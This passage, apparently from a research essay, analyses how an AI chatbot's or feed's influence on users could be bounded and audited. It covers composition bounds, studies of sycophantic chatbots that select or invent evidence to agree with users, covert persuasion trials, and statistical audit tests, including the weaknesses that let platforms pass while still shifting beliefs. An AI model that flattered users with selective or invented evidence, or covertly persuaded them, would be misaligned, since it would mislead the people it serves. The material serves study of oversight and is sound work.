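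| 20 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 86 points |
| 50 | 148 | 15% | 99 points |
| 100 | 22,026 | 100% (vacuous) | 100 points (vacuous) |

This calculation assumes that every reply pushes as hard as it can in the same direction. If the limit holds in both directions, so that no reply is much less likely than under the baseline either, that is improbable. The *advanced composition* theorem uses this fact. Apart from a small probability δ, it replaces the exponent Tε with

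ε × √(2T × ln(1/δ)) + Tε × (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 0.1, T = 100 and δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the factor is e^5.85, or about 350. This is far less than 22,000, but it would still allow a risk of 0.1% to rise to 35%. Across a hundred million conversations, this δ would also allow up to a thousand additional harms.

Quantilizers don't get this slower growth, because they don't keep a two-way limit. An exact quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q of replies makes each of them 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so there are no smaller ratios to offset the large ones. Keeping the best 90% at each turn gives a factor of 1/0.9^100, or about 38,000, after 100 turns. A developer could quantilize over whole conversations instead, but would then have to predict what the user will write.

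### A budget for each turn, conversation or person

A developer could instead fix a limit for the whole conversation and divide it among the replies. Spreading a total factor of 2 evenly over 100 replies leaves each with a factor of 1.007, which makes the assistant almost identical to the baseline. An uneven division is more practical. The assistant could depart from the baseline on the few replies where doing so helps most, then return to the baseline's replies once it has used up the limit. The bound still holds, because the factors in any one conversation never multiply to more than the total.

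Even this budget starts afresh with each conversation. Ten conversations with a factor of 2 allow a factor of 1,024 between them.

Kifer and colleagues describe the same difficulty in data that Facebook released to researchers. The company protected each action, such as a click or a share, instead of each person. In their example, a limit of 0.001 per action is roughly a limit of 1 for someone who took 1,000 actions and 3 for someone who took 3,000. They consider one interpretation of the guarantee almost vacuous at 3. Facebook chose its limit so that 99% of users had few enough actions to get strong protection.

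The same choice for a chatbot would protect its heaviest users least. Some are programmers at work, but others may be lonely people who talk to it all night.

The 99% figure is also easy to manipulate. Kifer and colleagues point out that adding 99 million inactive accounts to a million real ones would put every real user in the top 1%, and so outside the protected group. A chatbot company that counted dormant accounts would weaken its guarantee in the same way.

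They prefer a limit per person, which a developer can enforce by setting a maximum number of actions and discarding the rest. For a chatbot, this would mean switching to the baseline after a certain number of replies to the same user. A strict lifetime budget would run out for any regular user, so the developer would have to renew it at some point, perhaps monthly, and state the period as part of the guarantee. The limits for successive periods also multiply together.

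### How a sycophantic chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

Composition bounds describe what could happen, and real conversations may come nowhere near them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model one way in which small pushes could add up. In the model, a user wonders whether, for example, vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. Each round has four steps:

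1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each favours the truth with probability 60% and the falsehood with probability 40%.
3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
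4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot's only aim is to agree with the user, who starts out 50% sure of the falsehood. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user was ever at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

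Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, up or down, so the user crosses that line once reports favouring the falsehood outnumber those favouring the truth by 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that always flatters, it happened in half of the conversations. At π = 0.1, the rate was already significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put real models between 0.5 and 0.7. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often.

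They then tested two remedies. The first was to forbid false claims, so that the chatbot could flatter only by choosing which true evidence to report. This reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem. With two pieces of evidence, at least one favours a stated falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a flatterer can support the falsehood that often without lying. An impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time.

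The other remedy was to warn the user, who then had to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the chatbot was. The warning greatly lowered the rate, but the rate remained significantly above the impartial level for π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery became obvious and the user learned to discount it. With both remedies together, the rate was still significantly raised from π = 0.2 upwards. For a warned user, a sycophantic chatbot that told the truth was more dangerous than one that lied, probably because selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery.

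A limit on each reply may achieve little, as the truthful chatbot with π = 0.1 shows. It supports a stated falsehood in 42.4% of its replies instead of 40%, which is 1.06 times as often. An auditor who checked single replies would barely notice the difference, yet the rate of false certainty was significantly higher over 100 rounds. A factor of 1.06 per reply can compound to about 340 over a hundred replies.

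Batista and Griffiths analyse a similar situation in which the chatbot generates examples that fit the user's current guess. They prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't move, while each user grows more certain of whatever they guessed. Some users end up very far from their starting beliefs.

They also ran an experiment in which 557 people each saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had three rounds with a chatbot to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behavior, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot showed random examples. The default version also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random-example group than any other, which may explain part of the fivefold gap in discovery but is unlikely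 to explain all of it.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, because people can resist a chatbot by ignoring it. Someone who gives a chatbot's claims little weight will learn less from it than an ideal reasoner would, but will also be harder to mislead.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

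A field experiment suggests that most people's views are hard to change this way, at least on politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third also used it without the instruction, but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

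Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

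The difference probably arose because people in the covert group heard much less argument, not because of secrecy itself. Few everyday requests have anything to do with economic policy. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to its effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Removing the AI's facts and counterarguments weakened the effect sharply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

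This is good evidence against the idea that small influences always add up. A composition bound that assumed the worst case at every turn for eight weeks would have ruled nothing out, but the actual average effect was tiny. A developer who wants to know an assistant's likely effect on an election should rely on the experiment rather than the bound.

It provides much less evidence about delusional spirals. The covert chatbot argued against what people believed, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them, and its users may return to the same subject every day because they enjoy the agreement. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion, and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Such cases are far too rare to show up in an average over 3,160 people. Even the small average shift in the covert group, 0.034 standard deviations, could hide a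 badly affected minority. The average would be the same if 2% of people had moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else had moved.

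## Auditing influence without access to users

An outside auditor often can't experiment on a company's users or see the probabilities that an output limit depends on, but she may be able to query the system and collect its outputs. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, proposed an audit of social media feeds that requires only this access. They argue that the audit protects every user, whatever decision that user faces.

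### Comparing two feeds

The audit enforces rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two inputs". For example, a regulator might want health advice about COVID-19 not to depend on a user's politics. An input is everything the platform uses to choose posts, such as a user's history and contacts. The auditor can invent it, so she needs no real person's data. She then takes five steps:

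1. Create two inputs that differ only in the user's politics.
2. Run the platform's algorithm on each, which gives two feeds of m posts. Numbers describe each post, such as a score for its political slant.
3. Treat the posts in each feed as independent draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters, and estimate those parameters from each feed.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of estimates, weighted by the *Fisher information*, which says how precisely a post reveals the parameters.
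5. Fail the platform if the distance reaches a threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution.

With estimates θ₁ and θ₂, Fisher information I and a permitted false-alarm rate ε, the platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − ε)

The auditor repeats this for other pairs of inputs, and one failure is enough to fail the platform.

In the simplest case, each post has a single score, and the scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ. The Fisher information for the mean is then 1/σ². At ε = 5% the chi-squared value is 3.84, so the platform passes if the two estimated means differ by less than σ × √(2 × 3.84/m). This threshold is 0.62σ for m = 20 posts and 0.20σ for m = 200.

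Because the audit compares two users with each other, a platform that showed everybody the same false health advice would pass.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that posts are independent draws from a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distributions. As the number of posts grows without limit, a platform that treats both inputs identically fails the audit with probability at most ε. If the family has a single parameter, no other unbiased test (one at least as likely to flag a real difference as to raise a false alarm) detects real differences more often at the same false-alarm rate.

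This protects platforms from false accusations. Cen and Shah also claim that if a platform passes, any user's decisions would be indistinguishable under the two feeds. They reason that the inputs affect decisions only through the feed, so decisions can't reveal a difference that the feeds don't. This is the post-processing argument again, and it is sound. But failing to detect a difference in one pair of feeds does not show that there is none.

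Suppose the true means differ by 0.62 standard deviations and each feed has 20 posts. The platform then passes about half the time. If a user accepts a vaccine whenever the average post scores above the midpoint between the two means, they will accept it 92% of the time with one feed and 8% of the time with the other. A platform can therefore have an even chance of passing while reversing what someone is likely to do. Longer feeds don't prevent this, because with 200 posts a difference of 0.20 standard deviations has the same effect on such a user and the same chance of passing.

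The auditor can do better by running the algorithm many times on the same inputs and pooling the results. Ten feeds of 20 posts give her 200 posts per input, while the user still reads only 20. A difference of 0.62 would then almost never pass the audit.

### The "most gullible user"

Cen and Shah also defend the audit with a model of the reader. A user reads a feed, forms a belief about the parameters behind it, and chooses between two options based on that belief, so each user acts as a statistical estimator. The audit uses the *minimum-variance unbiased estimator*, which varies least from sample to sample of all the estimators that are right on average. Cen and Shah call the corresponding reader the "most gullible user". They argue that if the two feeds leave this reader with nearly the same belief, the feeds can't affect anyone else more.

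Cen and Shah divide readers other than the ideal one into two kinds. Some are biased: something other than the feed consistently pulls their beliefs, as with a person who favours vaccines whatever they read. Others are unbiased but have a higher variance, which Cen and Shah take as a sign of scepticism or skimming. In their example, one feed reports the true chance of rain and another exaggerates it. The ideal reader takes an umbrella only after seeing the second feed. A reader who always expects rain takes one after seeing either feed, as does a reader who distrusts forecasts and wants to be safe.

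However, bias can also make people easier to move. Suppose a reader's belief is three times the average score of the posts. This estimator is biased, but if two feeds have averages 0.5 apart, the reader's belief moves by 1.5, while the ideal reader's moves by 0.5. High variance doesn't imply scepticism either. Someone who remembers one random post out of 20 is unbiased, but has 20 times the ideal reader's variance because that post alone determines their belief.

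The argument rests on a formal result that, under certain conditions, if a best rule exists for choosing between the two options, it relies on the minimum-variance unbiased estimate. "Gullible" is therefore a misleading name for the hypothetical user, who is an excellent statistician.

Cen and Shah have a partial defence. The overreacting reader's beliefs are also three times as noisy, so an observer who saw only those beliefs would find the two feeds exactly as hard to tell apart as before. The audit therefore covers this reader if the standard is detectability. But a guarantee against manipulation has to limit the size of the effect, which is three times as large for this reader.

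Readers may also respond to features the auditor didn't record. If she scores posts only for political slant, a platform could make one feed much more frightening without changing her estimates. Cen and Shah acknowledge that someone could deliberately choose features that make the audit ineffective, and recommend testing several statistical models.

### Who has to prove what

The auditor presumes that the platform complies until the evidence shows otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the auditor and gives the company a reason to disclose as little as possible. Its example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law calls for "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify the presumption. If the presumption is that the tool is fair,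 an audit can't produce a significant result in favour of a fair tool, because a significance test can't confirm the presumption it tests.

The burden also matters in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about AI systems often fail before trial, because challengers need evidence to obtain disclosure but can get that evidence only through disclosure.

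An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption. The auditor sets a limit on the acceptable difference, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and passes the platform only if the data reject that assumption. In the normal example, the platform passes if the estimated difference plus 1.645 × σ × √(2/m) is below the limit. The table compares the two tests at the 5% level, with an equivalence limit of half a standard deviation.

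| Posts per feed | Largest estimated difference that passes Cen and Shah's audit | Largest that passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | None can pass |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

More data makes the first test harder to pass and the equivalence test easier, so a platform facing the equivalence test gains by giving the auditor more access. If its two feeds have the same true mean, the platform needs about 87 posts per feed for a 90% chance of passing.

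The regulator should base the limit on the effect on users. Suppose it wants no user's probability of any decision to differ by more than 5 percentage points between the two feeds. With feeds of 20 posts, the means can then differ by at most 0.028 standard deviations. A platform with identical means would need about 27,500 posts per input, or some 1,400 feeds, to have a 90% chance of demonstrating that it meets this limit. A computer could collect that many feeds in an afternoon, whereas a trial with that many people would be a major undertaking. The result also covers the overreacting reader, since it limits how much anyone's probability of a decision could differ between the feeds. It still depends on the auditor's statistical model. This example assumes that posts follow a normal distribution with a known spread, which is convenient but not realistic.

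### A baseline chosen by the user

Comparing two users can't reveal that a platform pushes both in the same direction. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) therefore compares each user's filtered feed with a baseline feed, which is what that user would see without filtering. On Twitter, the baseline could be posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. The paper's default baseline draws posts at random from sources the user has agreed to see, such as friends and followed pages. The platform may add advertisements and suggestions as long as the filtered feed stays close to the baseline.

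The method is nearly the same as before. The auditor collects both feeds for each input, shuffles them so she doesn't know which is which, and estimates the parameters of each. She calculates the distance twice, once with each feed's Fisher information, and fails the platform if either result is too large. The theorem again bounds only false alarms, and the bound holds as the number of posts approaches infinity.

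To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, an auditor who checks more inputs has to make each test more lenient. With 30 posts per feed, unknown mean and variance, and equal estimated variances, the test allows a difference of up to 0.63 standard deviations if the auditor checks one input, and up to 1.15 for each input if the auditor checks 1,000. About 100 posts per feed would bring the limit for 1,000 inputs back to 0.63, so an auditor can cover many kinds of user with a fairly modest increase in posts per feed.

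Cen and colleagues tested the audit in simulations with 30 posts, a 1% false-alarm rate and 1,000 runs per setting. The baseline scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The filtered feed failed the audit more often as its mean and variance moved away from these values, but the platform still had some freedom to alter the feed. For example, if it shifted the mean by 0.5, it could pass more often by slightly increasing the variance.

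This happens because varied posts carry less Fisher information about the mean. Both papers present this effect as an advantage, since it would give platforms a reason to mix viewpoints instead of building echo chambers. Cen and Shah prove that under some conditions a platform can pass the audit without losing any revenue. I would count the effect as a weakness for a manipulation guarantee.

A platform that doubles the spread of scores in both feeds may also double the gap between their averages, so adding variety can allow it to influence users more.

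Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline itself has a weakness. If a user follows accounts that promote conspiracy theories, the baseline feed is full of those theories, and a filtered feed that matches it passes the audit.

### Auditing over time

A platform could also behave well during a single audit and badly afterwards. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, designed a test that follows feeds over a period, with each item depending on the one before. For each user, the auditor compares the filtered feed with a reference feed that leaves out the platform's self-serving choices, and finds the kind of content after which the two feeds differ most in what comes next. The auditor then scores the platform by averaging these largest differences over all users.

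The test has a lower and a higher limit. With a probability the auditor chooses, it should pass any platform that scores below the lower limit and fail any that scores above the higher one. Platforms that score in between may pass or fail. A platform also fails if it supplies too little data. Passing is therefore evidence that the influence is small, and Cen and Shah's audit can't provide such evidence.

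However, the proof that bad platforms fail has a gap. The score takes each user's worst kind of content and then averages over users, while the test averages over users separately for each kind of content. Suppose there are 100 users and 100 kinds of content, and the platform completely changes what follows sports posts for one user, what follows recipes for another, and so on. The score is then at its maximum, but the average difference for any one kind of content is only 1% of the maximum, so the platform would probably pass if the lower limit were 1% of the maximum or more. Personalized manipulation could follow a similar pattern.

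Even a correct average would miss a small minority. If a platform completely changed the feeds of the hundred most susceptible people in the example population and left everyone else's unchanged, the score would be 0.01% of the maximum. Huleihel and Refael concede that their approach would not stop a platform from targeting a few users who might decide an election.

Huleihel and Refael prefer averages because the "most gullible user" may be unrealistically gullible and cause false alarms, and because fake accounts could pose as gullible people. The second objection applies to a variant they mention, which uses the largest difference for any actual user, but not to Cen and Shah's method, whose gullible user is a mathematical construct. The variant still seems better for protecting susceptible people, because an auditor can investigate a suspicious account but can't identify a susceptible person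 from an average.

Neither framework has been tested on a real platform. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, and Huleihel and Refael leave tests on real data to future work. Their formulas for how much data an audit requires also contain unspecified constants, so an auditor can't yet calculate the amount.

### From feeds to conversations

An auditor can ignore the reader of a feed because the feed is finished before anyone reads it. In a conversation with a chatbot, the user's reaction becomes part of the next input. Someone who overreacts to a frightening answer, for example, writes a more frightened message, which the chatbot then answers. No single hypothetical reader can stand in for everyone, because different readers lead the chatbot into different conversations. Successive replies also depend on each other, so the auditor can't treat them like independent posts.

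Existing audits of language models mostly avoid the problem by fixing the prompt. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several replies to a prompt and several to an altered version of it. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the similarities within the first set with those between the two sets. They then shuffle the replies between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it would suit paired messages like those Jiang and colleagues used to study the targeting of customers in financial trouble.

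Rauba and colleagues state that a negative result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning. The test is especially likely to miss rare replies. If the altered prompt produces a dangerous reply once in a thousand times, a sample of 100 replies contains none about 90% of the time.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model's scores for some behaviour with those of a baseline model. The auditor can check the results after every reply without raising the false-alarm rate, and can set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't count. Under certain assumptions, the test eventually detects any shift larger than the tolerance, but until then the auditor presumes there isn't one.

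*Noisy but Valid* (2026) assumes that a model's failure rate is at or above the limit, so the model passes only if the data show otherwise. By the rule of three, about 300 randomly chosen replies without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But this covers only the average failure rate over prompts, and the graders decide what counts as a failure, which need not involve any change in a user's beliefs.

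Trials with real users measure how people respond, but their negative results can still be misread as evidence that the model had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues used chi-squared tests with the null hypothesis that the experimental condition made no difference. A nonsignificant result in these tests does not rule out an effect.

A better audit for chatbots could start from logged conversations, with users' consent. The auditor would cut each one off at a random point, generate many possible next replies from both the assistant and a baseline model, and run an equivalence test on the two sets. The logs would include messages from real people in distress that an auditor inventing prompts might never think of. The audit would not cover conversations unlike any in the sample, and because it takes each history as given, it could miss small influences that add up over many turns. To detect those,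 the auditor would have to let both systems hold whole conversations with real or simulated users.
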